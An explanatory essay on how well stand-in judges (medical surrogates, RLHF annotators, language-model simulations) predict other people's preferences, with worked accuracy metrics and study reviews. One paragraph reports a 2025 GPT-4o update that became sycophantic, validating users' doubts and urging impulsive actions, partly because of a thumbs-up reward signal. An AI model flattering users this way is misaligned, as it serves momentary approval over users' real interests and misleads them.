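# How well one person's judgments can stand in for another's values in AI feedback

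## What a stand-in judge is asked to do

A stand-in is a person or model that judges on behalf of someone else. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, hospital staff ask a relative or friend, called the surrogate, what the patient would have chosen. Companies that build AI chatbots likewise pay people, usually called annotators, to compare answers meant for strangers, then train the chatbot towards the answers the annotators prefer. Bioethicists have tested surrogates for decades, mostly by asking patient and surrogate the same question separately and counting how often their answers match. Similar tests of annotators are more recent and fewer.

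### A daughter decides for her father

Suppose a man has had a major stroke. He has been in a coma for some months, a machine breathes for him, and his doctor thinks he is unlikely to wake. He left no written instructions, so the staff ask his daughter whether they should try to restart his heart if it stops. The medical details come from a scenario that researchers have put to real patients, which is reproduced in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The daughter's role is routine, since most US states have a standard ranking of relatives for patients who never named a surrogate.

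Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, she tries to make the decision her father would make if he were able to. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) gives the question clinical ethicists ask themselves: "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" Her own feelings about life on a ventilator should not affect the decision. If he told her more than once that he was a fighter and that doctors should keep going whatever happened, she should tell the staff to restart his heart, even if she would refuse the same treatment for herself and thinks refusing is wiser.

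Under the *best-interests standard*, the daughter would consider what is good for her father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this standard to beneficence, the duty to do people good, and substituted judgment to respect for autonomy. Lawyers have traditionally interpreted best interests generically, as what a reasonable person would want, and the main goods are comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost capacities. On that reading, she may well have to refuse resuscitation, since even if it succeeded it would only return him to the same coma.

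Under the orthodox legal view, a surrogate first follows the patient's advance directive (instructions written while still competent). If there isn't one, she works out what he would have chosen from what she knows of his values and past decisions. She turns to his best interests only if she knows too little to do that, or if he never had the capacity to decide. This order is meant to keep a patient from losing the right to decide his own treatment when he falls ill. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add a practical reason in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Often no option is medically best, and the choice depends on how the patient would trade a longer life against a better one.

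In practice the two standards can overlap. Much of what is good for a person is getting what she values, so a careful judgment of her best interests starts to resemble substituted judgment. But the standards can also conflict as a person changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a woman who finds the prospect of dementia degrading and rules out treatment that would prolong such a life. Once she has dementia she no longer minds, and she enjoys gardening and music. Her surrogate can follow her earlier decision or serve her present interests, and philosophers disagree about which should take priority.

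### How annotators' choices train an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model towards outputs that people's comparisons suggest they prefer. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, whose training Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out step by step. In its simplest form the process runs like this:

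1. A user sends a prompt.
2. The model writes two answers to it.
3. An annotator reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one.
4. The company trains a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of such picks, until it gives higher scores to the kinds of answer that annotators choose.
5. The assistant then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

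The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r(x, y)*. Training fits these numbers so that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

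The formula takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the user. If two people type the same words, a given answer gets the same score for both, however different their lives are, unless the prompt also includes something about them.

The annotators also worked without the user present. There were about 40 contractors, and to limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator could misread what a user meant, and that annotators could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. One of their sample prompts, which the researchers wrote to resemble real ones, reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A surgeon close to burnout or a bored trainee could have sent that, and the annotator would have only those eleven words to go on. The researchers claim only that the procedure fits the model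 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

Companies have since added to this method. Anthropic describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and it also trains its models on written principles. An annotator's choice is now one of several influences on training, but a stranger still chooses on the user's behalf.

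In AI feedback, the user is able to answer, so a company could in principle ask her. This is a large difference from the hospital, where the daughter decides because her father cannot answer.

### Four questions about one prompt

"Pick the better answer" sounds like one task. An annotator could take it as any of four questions:

- Which answer do you prefer?
- Which answer would this user prefer?
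- Which answer would most users prefer?
- Which answer is best for this user?

Suppose a user writes that she has spent nine years in the same job, wants to resign on Friday, and would like a blunt opinion on whether she should. The model offers four answers. Answer A says yes in two lines, telling her that nine years is plenty and she should hand in her notice. Answer B is just as short and says no, because she should never resign without a signed offer elsewhere. Answer C sets out the considerations on each side at some length and leaves the decision to her. Answer D tells her not to resign on Friday, and to find out first what she would forfeit by leaving now and how long her savings would last.

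The annotator prefers answer B because he once quit a job on impulse and had a bad year. The user has made up her mind after a month of listening to friends hedge, and would choose A. Suppose a survey of people who send such prompts would show that most favour C. The best answer for her is D, because her employer's pension contributions become hers to keep in six weeks, a fact she has forgotten and the annotator cannot know.

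| Question to the annotator | Right pick | What could show a pick to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | B | Little, beyond the annotator's own answer on another day |
| Which would this user prefer? | A | The user's own choice |
| Which would most users prefer? | C | A survey of users |
| Which is best for this user? | D | Facts about her life, plus a view of what is good for her |

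Questions about an annotator's own preference are the easiest to answer honestly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw two responses side by side and selected the one they would prefer to receive. Problems start when someone treats the answer as evidence of what another person prefers. A man who picks a cautious "no" over a "yes" has reported his own preference accurately, but a reward model trained on his choice will favor the "no" even for a woman who wanted a "yes".

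Asking what a particular user would prefer assumes that the user exists, but some prompts have no real user behind them. For the CoVal dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of a series of synthetic prompts attributed to a hypothetical user. The design suits their aim of bringing out the values behind people's rankings, such as empathy versus directness. But because the user is hypothetical, the rankings can't be used to test whether anyone guessed a user's wishes correctly.

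It is easier to find out what most people want than what one person wants, and for many purposes that is good enough. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A daughter who knew only that figure would do well to refuse life support on her father's behalf, but she would be wrong if he were a self-described fighter who would want to be kept alive.

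What a user likes can differ from what is good for her, as happened with OpenAI's own product in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it thinks contributed to the problem along with other changes. Users in a small trial before the launch seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started. The clicks were users' own reactions rather than an annotator's guesses, but they were not enough to determine what would be good for those users.

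Some philosophers and computer scientists would replace preferences with a different standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose AI system should meet the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected have agreed on. An annotator who followed that ideal would come close to asking what is best for the user. The two can differ, because a good assistant presumably gives some weight to a user's plain request for bluntness even if bluntness doesn't help them.

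Small changes in a task's wording can change which question an annotator answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which has annotators report on other people's views, with a request to evaluate whether an output is offensive, which can be read in several ways. OpenAI's instruction to its annotators to make sure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless doesn't specify whose idea of helpfulness should count.

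The word "helpful" has the same problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. On the resignation prompt, those readings plausibly favour C, A and D respectively. The annotators would then appear to disagree about values when they had only interpreted the word differently. Asking each of them again a week later wouldn't reveal this, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

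### First-person and third-person labels

A label is a recorded judgment that researchers use to train or test a model. A *first-person label* records someone's own judgment of what they prefer or feel, and a *third-person label* records somebody else's judgment of it. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) make this distinction in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, which is about chatbots that adapt to individual users, and they treat the user's own judgment as the gold standard.

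The annotator's vote for B is a first-person label as long as it is taken to be about the annotator. Once a company bases what the user should receive on that vote, it is using it as a third-person label, and the record doesn't show the change. If the annotator had tried to work out what the user wanted, the label would have been third-person from the start.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, accept labels from outsiders when the facts are public, as with parts of speech, and when it is useful to know how a range of outsiders see something, as with whether a comment is toxic. They have doubts about outsiders' labels for private states such as emotions. They had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in them, then assigned six other people to label each post. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,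 with 1 being perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

Models trained on observers' labels learn the observers' view. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested emotion-recognition models trained on such labels against speakers' reports of their own feelings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored about 0 for how activated speakers felt and about 0.3 for how positive or negative the feeling was. The second score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker. A reward model is in a similar position because it also learns from observers, but these scores do not carry over to it, since choosing between two answers is a different task from reading a mood.

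In medicine, researchers have to collect the first-person label before a person loses the ability to decide. The father in the coma can't say whether his daughter judged his wishes correctly, and Earp and colleagues note that if he recovers, his answer may differ from the one he would have given before. Researchers therefore ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in situations they might one day face, and have their relatives predict the answers.

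Anyone who relies on a stand-in or evaluates one needs to know how often the stand-in is right and what improves their accuracy. A right answer is easiest to define when the stand-in is asked what a particular person would choose, because that person's own answer can serve as the check. In the patient studies, Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates matched the patient's own answer about 68% of the time.

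Some scholars think that how often surrogates guess correctly is the wrong thing to study. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) argues that the research is inundated with "Newlywed Game" designs, named after the American television show in which couples guessed each other's answers, and that focusing on scores hides how surrogates actually decide. This is a fair criticism of research on families, because a daughter at a bedside may be thinking about much more than predicting what the patient would want, and her accuracy doesn't capture any of that. The criticism applies less to annotators, because the reward model learns only from their choices, and whatever else they were thinking never reaches the user.

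## How to measure a stand-in's accuracy

Suppose researchers describe the coma scenario to 100 people who can still decide for themselves, and ask each of them about one treatment. Seventy refuse it and 30 accept it. A stand-in who knows something about each person then predicts all 100 answers without seeing them. The results come out like this:

| | Stand-in predicts refusal | Stand-in predicts acceptance | Total |
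|---|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Person accepts | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the person's own answer:

raw agreement = matches / cases = (54 + 14) / 100 = 68%.

This happens to equal the figure that Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates. But somebody who had never met any of these people could predict refusal every time and be right about 70 of them. That score is the *majority baseline*, the raw agreement reached by always predicting the most common answer:

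majority baseline = people who give the most common answer / cases = 70 / 100 = 70%.

A rule based on what most people want has also matched relatives' accuracy in the patient studies. The same comparison applies to AI judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to a user's stored memories picked the answer the user preferred 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both scores were better than a coin toss but close to the majority baseline.

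The stand-in and the rule differ only on the 30 people for whom the stand-in predicts acceptance. The rule is right about 16 of them and the stand-in about 14, which is much too small a gap to mean anything. (With 100 cases, a score of 68% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 59% to 77%.)

The stand-in and the rule differ far more in who suffers from their mistakes. The stand-in is right about 54 of the 70 people who refuse (77%) and 14 of the 30 who accept (47%). If doctors followed it, 16 people would get a treatment they didn't want and 16 would miss one they did. The rule is right about everyone who refuses and wrong about everyone who accepts, so if doctors followed it, nobody would get an unwanted treatment but 30 people would miss a wanted one. Choosing between the two means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. A hospital that cared most about never withholding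 a wanted treatment could reasonably prefer the stand-in, despite its lower score.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some matches would occur even if the stand-in knew nothing about anyone. Imagine shuffling the stand-in's 100 predictions and dealing them out at random. A refusal prediction would land on a refuser in 70% × 70% = 49% of cases, and an acceptance prediction on an accepter in 30% × 30% = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the stand-in gets from there towards a perfect score:

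kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24.

Shuffling the rule's predictions changes nothing, because they are all the same. Its raw agreement and chance agreement are both 70%, so its kappa is 0.

So the rule has the higher raw agreement and the stand-in has the higher kappa. The stand-in can partly distinguish people who accept from people who refuse, which the rule can't do at all. But slightly more than half of the people it predicts will accept actually refuse, so someone who cared only about the number of correct predictions would do best to ignore the stand-in and predict refusal for everyone.

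Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common each answer is. If 90% of people refuse a second treatment, and the stand-in still correctly predicts 77% of refusals and 47% of acceptances, raw agreement rises to 74%, because there are more refusers and they are easier to predict. Kappa falls to 0.14. Readers who saw only one of these figures would wrongly conclude that the stand-in had got better or worse. This makes kappas from studies of different treatments hard to compare. A study that prints the full table of counts lets readers calculate any of these measures.

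### How often people agree with themselves

All of these measures treat the person's recorded answer as correct. People do not always give the same answer twice, however, and a stand-in can hardly be expected to predict a slip. *Retest agreement* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again:

retest agreement = cases with the same answer both times / cases asked twice.

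In AI feedback, people's agreement with their own earlier judgments can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own queries again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the pairs. They kept their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

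Researchers often divide a stand-in's accuracy by retest agreement, reasoning that nobody can predict a person better than she predicts herself. If retest agreement among the 100 patients were 85%, the stand-in's 68% would become 80% "of human consistency", and the rule's 70% would become 82%. This adjustment makes every predictor look better, including one that uses no information about the individual.

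The reasoning behind the division is also wrong, because retest agreement is not a strict ceiling. It compares two error-prone answers, whereas a predictor is scored against only one answer. Suppose each person has a fixed preference, but each answer independently misreports it 8% of the time, because the person misreads the question or ticks the wrong box. Two answers match if both are right (0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6%) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%), so retest agreement is about 85%. A predictor who knew everyone's real preference would miss only when the recorded answer was a slip, and would score 92%, or 108% "of human consistency".

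With two possible answers and slips of this kind, the best possible score follows from retest agreement *R*:

best possible score = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

The new reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted users' clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% of clear preferences that users repeated on retest. If all the changed answers were slips, a perfect predictor would score higher, about 85%, and the reward model would still have considerable room to improve. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 46 repeats of clear preferences.

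Retest agreement can overstate or understate how reliable a person's answers are. A person who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes her look more reliable than she is. If she changes her mind between the two tests, agreement falls even though both answers were accurate, and a well-informed stand-in could have matched each one at the time. The retest figure alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

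### How stable patients' preferences are

Studies have measured patients' consistency by asking the same people about end-of-life care more than once. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 such studies, 24 of which had usable figures. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable. The review gives no average because the studies differed so much in their questions, their intervals and what they counted as stable.

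Preferences were generally steadier among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. They were also steadier among patients who had done some advance care planning. Refusals tended to be more stable than acceptances. In the 100-person example, if the 30 people who accept treatment are less sure of their answers than the 70 who refuse, some of the stand-in's low accuracy with them reflects their own wavering.

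*Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain, who answered questions about six illness scenarios twice, 18 months apart. Their preferences did not change in 86% of cases, close to the 85% assumed above. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, 104 patients chose between life-prolonging care and comfort care. After one month, 81% gave the same answer, but only 68% did so throughout a follow-up of up to three months.

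A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It covered 25 studies published after 2014, with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. The reviewers say this challenges the earlier belief that goals and preferences are stable. They attribute that belief to studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart.

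Part of the disagreement comes from how instability is defined. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change during a study, and patients who answer more often have more chances to change. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing. Reporting errors alone could produce a similar pattern. If people never changed their minds but gave the wrong answer by mistake 8% of the time, about 15% would seem to change over two rounds and 44% over seven.

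Slips are unlikely to explain all of the changes. Some of the studies linked changes to a recent hospital stay, depression or a poor understanding of the prognosis, and these changes look more like real changes of mind. A daughter who knows what her father wanted last spring may therefore be wrong about what he wants today. Researchers who test surrogates should report how long after the patient's answer the surrogate predicted it, and how often patients change their own answers over a similar interval.

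### What a language model knows about one person

Many surveys use scales instead of yes-or-no questions. For these, the equivalent of the majority baseline is the item mean, the average answer to a question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use it to examine language models that predict how specific people will answer. They reviewed 77 papers on such models and found six that applied the models and compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

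Their method splits an answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

Suppose the average answer to a question about a new tax, the *item mean*, is 60 out of 100, and a woman answers 75. She tends to answer 5 points higher than other people on any question, and those 5 points are her *person signal*. Her views on this particular tax add another 12 points, her *person-by-item signal*. The remaining −2 is *noise*, which would change if she answered again. These three parts add up to her *deviation*, the 15 points between her answer and the item mean. A stand-in that predicts 60 for everyone will often be close, even though it predicts nothing about how she differs from other people.

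Ahn and colleagues applied this to four public datasets. For each one, they took predictions from a model that earlier researchers had built and compared them with a baseline that predicts the average of the other participants' answers.

| Dataset | What people answered | Language model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | Over 500 questions on personality, economic preferences and other traits, some of them twice | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 |
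| Megastudy | New studies with participants from the same pool | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| SocSci210 | 210 social science experiments, 40 of them kept out of the model's training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 |
| ANES | A US political survey from 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but the datasets define it differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The baseline scores higher in all four rows, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't see. A question nobody has answered yet has no item mean. The result still undermines any claim that a high accuracy score shows knowledge of the individual.

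To measure directly how well the models predicted differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then correlated the remaining deviations. The squared correlation, which would be 100% for a perfect match, ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. When they reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else, the figure fell from 4.44% to almost zero, which shows that the predictions contained some information about the individual.

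A low figure could mean that the models miss a lot, or that people's deviations are mostly random. Twin-2K-500 can separate these explanations because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The variance in their deviations was 61.2% stable and 38.8% noise. The stable part was 54.8 points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 points of person signal. People's stable differences therefore come mostly from how they feel about particular things, and only slightly from a general tendency to answer high or low.

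The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. These data also confirm that retest agreement is not an upper limit on a predictor's accuracy. The two sets of deviations correlated at 0.612, so an earlier answer explains about 37% of the variance in a later one (0.612 squared). A predictor that captured only the stable part, but captured it exactly, would explain 61.2%.

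More information about the person helped somewhat. In the Megastudy, the match between predicted and actual deviations rose from 0.10% with no description of the person to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with their full earlier survey records. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. A simple statistical model reached 9.00% from the same records once it had also learned from other participants' answers to each question. The records therefore held more information about these people than the language model extracted, though the other participants' answers gave the statistical model an advantage.

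In the Megastudy, fine-tuning a model on people's answers made its predictions worse in a way that ordinary accuracy checks might miss. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated population looked more realistic. But the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points of variance, which means it matched its more varied answers to the wrong people.

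The results also depended heavily on the topic. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's stable differences were almost as large. A judge tested only on political attitudes could therefore score well and still barely predict a person's taste in chatbot answers. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the descriptions of people lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them.

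### The 85% figure

The best-known claim that a language model can imitate specific people comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. In the original version of the paper, a language model given a participant's interview reproduced their answers 85% as accurately as the participant did two weeks later.

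The 85% is a ratio of the kind described above, with retest agreement as the denominator, so it does not mean that the model got 85% of the answers right. A November 2026 revision, which uses a newer model, gives the raw figures, and the last two columns here are calculated from them.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest agreement (79.5%) | Share of the gap from baseline to retest |
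|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. If the baseline was about the same in the original version, the interviews closed roughly 40% of the gap between knowing nothing about a person and matching her own consistency. Even this estimate is generous, because a perfect predictor could score higher than her own consistency.

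The interviews did, however, raise accuracy by 10 points over the baseline, whereas the models that Ahn and colleagues tested fell below theirs. Park and colleagues' newer model may explain some of this difference. The questions probably matter too, since participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interviews and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Park and colleagues also checked whether the model was describing the person or people in general. When the model had only demographics, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. When it had the interview and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the uninformed model's 64% of the time.

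None of this carried over to games played for real money, where the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. The fine-tuned model reduced its error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so the lower error doesn't show that it predicted individuals better.

### Answers with no preference behind them

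Accuracy measures also assume that the person's answer expresses a preference. Survey researchers have doubted this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. An answer with no opinion behind it is usually called a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human feedback on AI: PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a request is.

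Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", a friendly greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't think of any reason to have a strong view about the content. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These labels are the researchers' interpretations, and since they picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common each type is in feedback in general.

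PluriHarms offers a cleaner test because it contains three pairs of requests that differ only in wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Knowing which wording she saw would have helped a stand-in predict her score more than knowing her values.

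Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a company would train on. They simulated panels of five annotators voting on whether each request was harmful, and report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error, it should not shift the average in one direction.

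The 18.6% needs careful reading because the filter removed half of the annotators, not just a few careless ones, and didn't use retest agreement. It compared how widely a person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how widely they varied among random groups of requests that person had rated. Somebody who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would score as inconsistent. The appendix reports 17 changed labels when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Since removing the consistent annotators also changed labels, some of the changes presumably come from having a different panel. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

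The examples of people contradicting themselves on identical content are harder to dismiss, and they affect how to score a stand-in. If a user would give "Hello" a 10 today and a 100 tomorrow, a stand-in who guesses 50 has not misjudged her. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how common this is by repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, until each annotator has 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

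### A checklist for accuracy claims

Any claim about a stand-in's accuracy should come with the following numbers, shown here with their values from the 100-person example:

- The number of people and judgments, with a margin of error for the main result (100 people, 59% to 77%).
- Raw agreement, even if the headline figure is a ratio (68%).
- The majority baseline on the same cases, or the item mean's score if people answered on a scale (70%).
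- Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa, with the full table of counts (58% and 0.24).
- Accuracy for each answer separately (77% for people who refuse, 47% for those who accept).
- Retest agreement, with the number of repeats and the time between them (85%, if slips occur 8% of the time).
- For answers on a scale, the correlation between predicted and actual deviations from the item mean (not applicable to a yes-or-no question).

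## What relatives' predictions of patients' wishes have shown

In most studies of surrogates, one person says which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, and a relative separately predicts those answers. Usually neither of them has the illness, and nobody's treatment depends on what they say.

*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) is one of the largest studies of this kind. It covered 2,750 married couples, mostly in their mid-60s, in which one partner had graduated from a Wisconsin high school in 1957. Interviewers described two scenarios by telephone, both involving a serious illness with very low chances of survival. In the first, the person's mind was intact but they were in "severe and constant physical pain". In the second, they had little pain but only a limited ability to speak, walk or recognise others.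 Each person chose between continuing all treatment and stopping everything that would prolong life, and the Wisconsin graduates then predicted their spouses' choices. They were right 74% of the time for the pain scenario and 87% for the other.

The usual figure for relatives' accuracy, 68%, comes from a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The review covered 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life, such as a ventilator or resuscitation.

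The 19,526 answers make the 68% look more precise than it is. Each pair gave between seven and eight answers on average, and a daughter who misjudges her father in one scenario will probably misjudge him in similar ones. The figure also averages over the scenarios the 16 research teams chose, and a different mix could easily have changed it.

### Accuracy depends on the scenario

In *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler and colleagues asked chronically ill older patients whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. Family members and doctors predicted the answers. Agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, depending on the scenario and who made the prediction, and Cohen's kappa was never above 0.3. Most of the patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so a stand-in could match many of them without knowing anything about them. Yet 87% of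 the patients thought their relatives would represent their wishes accurately.

Seriously ill patients are not obviously easier to predict than other patients. In *The Accuracy of Substituted Judgments in Patients with Terminal Diagnoses*, Sulmasy et al. (1998) interviewed 250 patients with conditions such as lung cancer, heart failure and AIDS, 50 general medical patients, and a surrogate for each of the 300. They asked about ten treatments in each of three scenarios: permanent coma, severe dementia, and a coma with a small chance of recovery. Surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 66% of the time. They did better for permanent coma than for the other two scenarios, probably because most people feel the same way about a permanent coma but disagree more when there is a small chance of recovery.

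Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles on how well relatives understand the wishes of people who have dementia or might develop it. The median accuracy was 71%. About half of the studies reported figures between 64% and 75%, but the full range was 33% to 100%, and the 100% came from a group of eight pairs. The median is only a rough guide, because a tiny trial counts as much as a large survey and the table includes two analyses of the same Wisconsin couples.

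The studies in that review disagree about which scenarios are hard to predict. Bravo and colleagues found in 2017 that surrogates were 71% accurate about severe dementia but 36% accurate about stroke. In a 2016 study by Dening and colleagues, accuracy was 51% for the patient's current health, 36% for severe stroke and coma, and 30% for cancer. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found accuracy as high as 99% for current health. Differences this large are unlikely to be due only to how well the relatives knew the patients.

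Some of the variation comes from the number of possible answers. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swiss survey in which 667 people aged 50 or over predicted how important their partner would consider 11 aspects of the end of life, such as living without pain or choosing where to die. The scale had four points, from "very important" to "not important". On average, people picked the exact point for 5.1 of the 11 aspects, or 46%. When the same predictions were counted as correct if they fell on the right half of the scale, the average rose to 8.6, or 78%. A study with two possible answers will therefore tend to report much higher accuracy than one with four, even if the relatives in both are equally well informed.

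The Swiss survey also covered three treatment decisions, and people's wishes changed sharply with the circumstances. In their current health, 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. But 94.6% would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to make decisions and doctors thought recovery unlikely. It seems reasonable to want resuscitation while well and to refuse it after permanently losing the ability to make decisions, though Meier and colleagues call this an inconsistency that might confuse surrogates. A daughter who knows her father wanted resuscitation when he was healthy may therefore know very little about what he would want after a stroke.

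Spalding (2021) examined 25 studies in *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making*. The studies generally found that surrogates predict patients' wishes poorly, but their inconsistent methods make them hard to summarise, and their results may not generalise. Spalding recommends standardised scenarios, which could help researchers find out whether relatives really are worse at predicting wishes about stroke than about dementia, or whether the difference comes from the questionnaires.

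### A rule with no knowledge of the patient

A year after their review, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether relatives predict better than a rule based on public opinion. Surveys suggested that many Americans would want life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of an acceptable life, and that most considered life without the ability to reason, remember or communicate no better than death. The researchers turned this into a rule:

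- If there is at least a 1% chance that the patient will end up able to reason, remember and communicate, predict that the patient wants the treatment.
- If the chance that the patient will permanently lack those abilities is above 99%, predict refusal.

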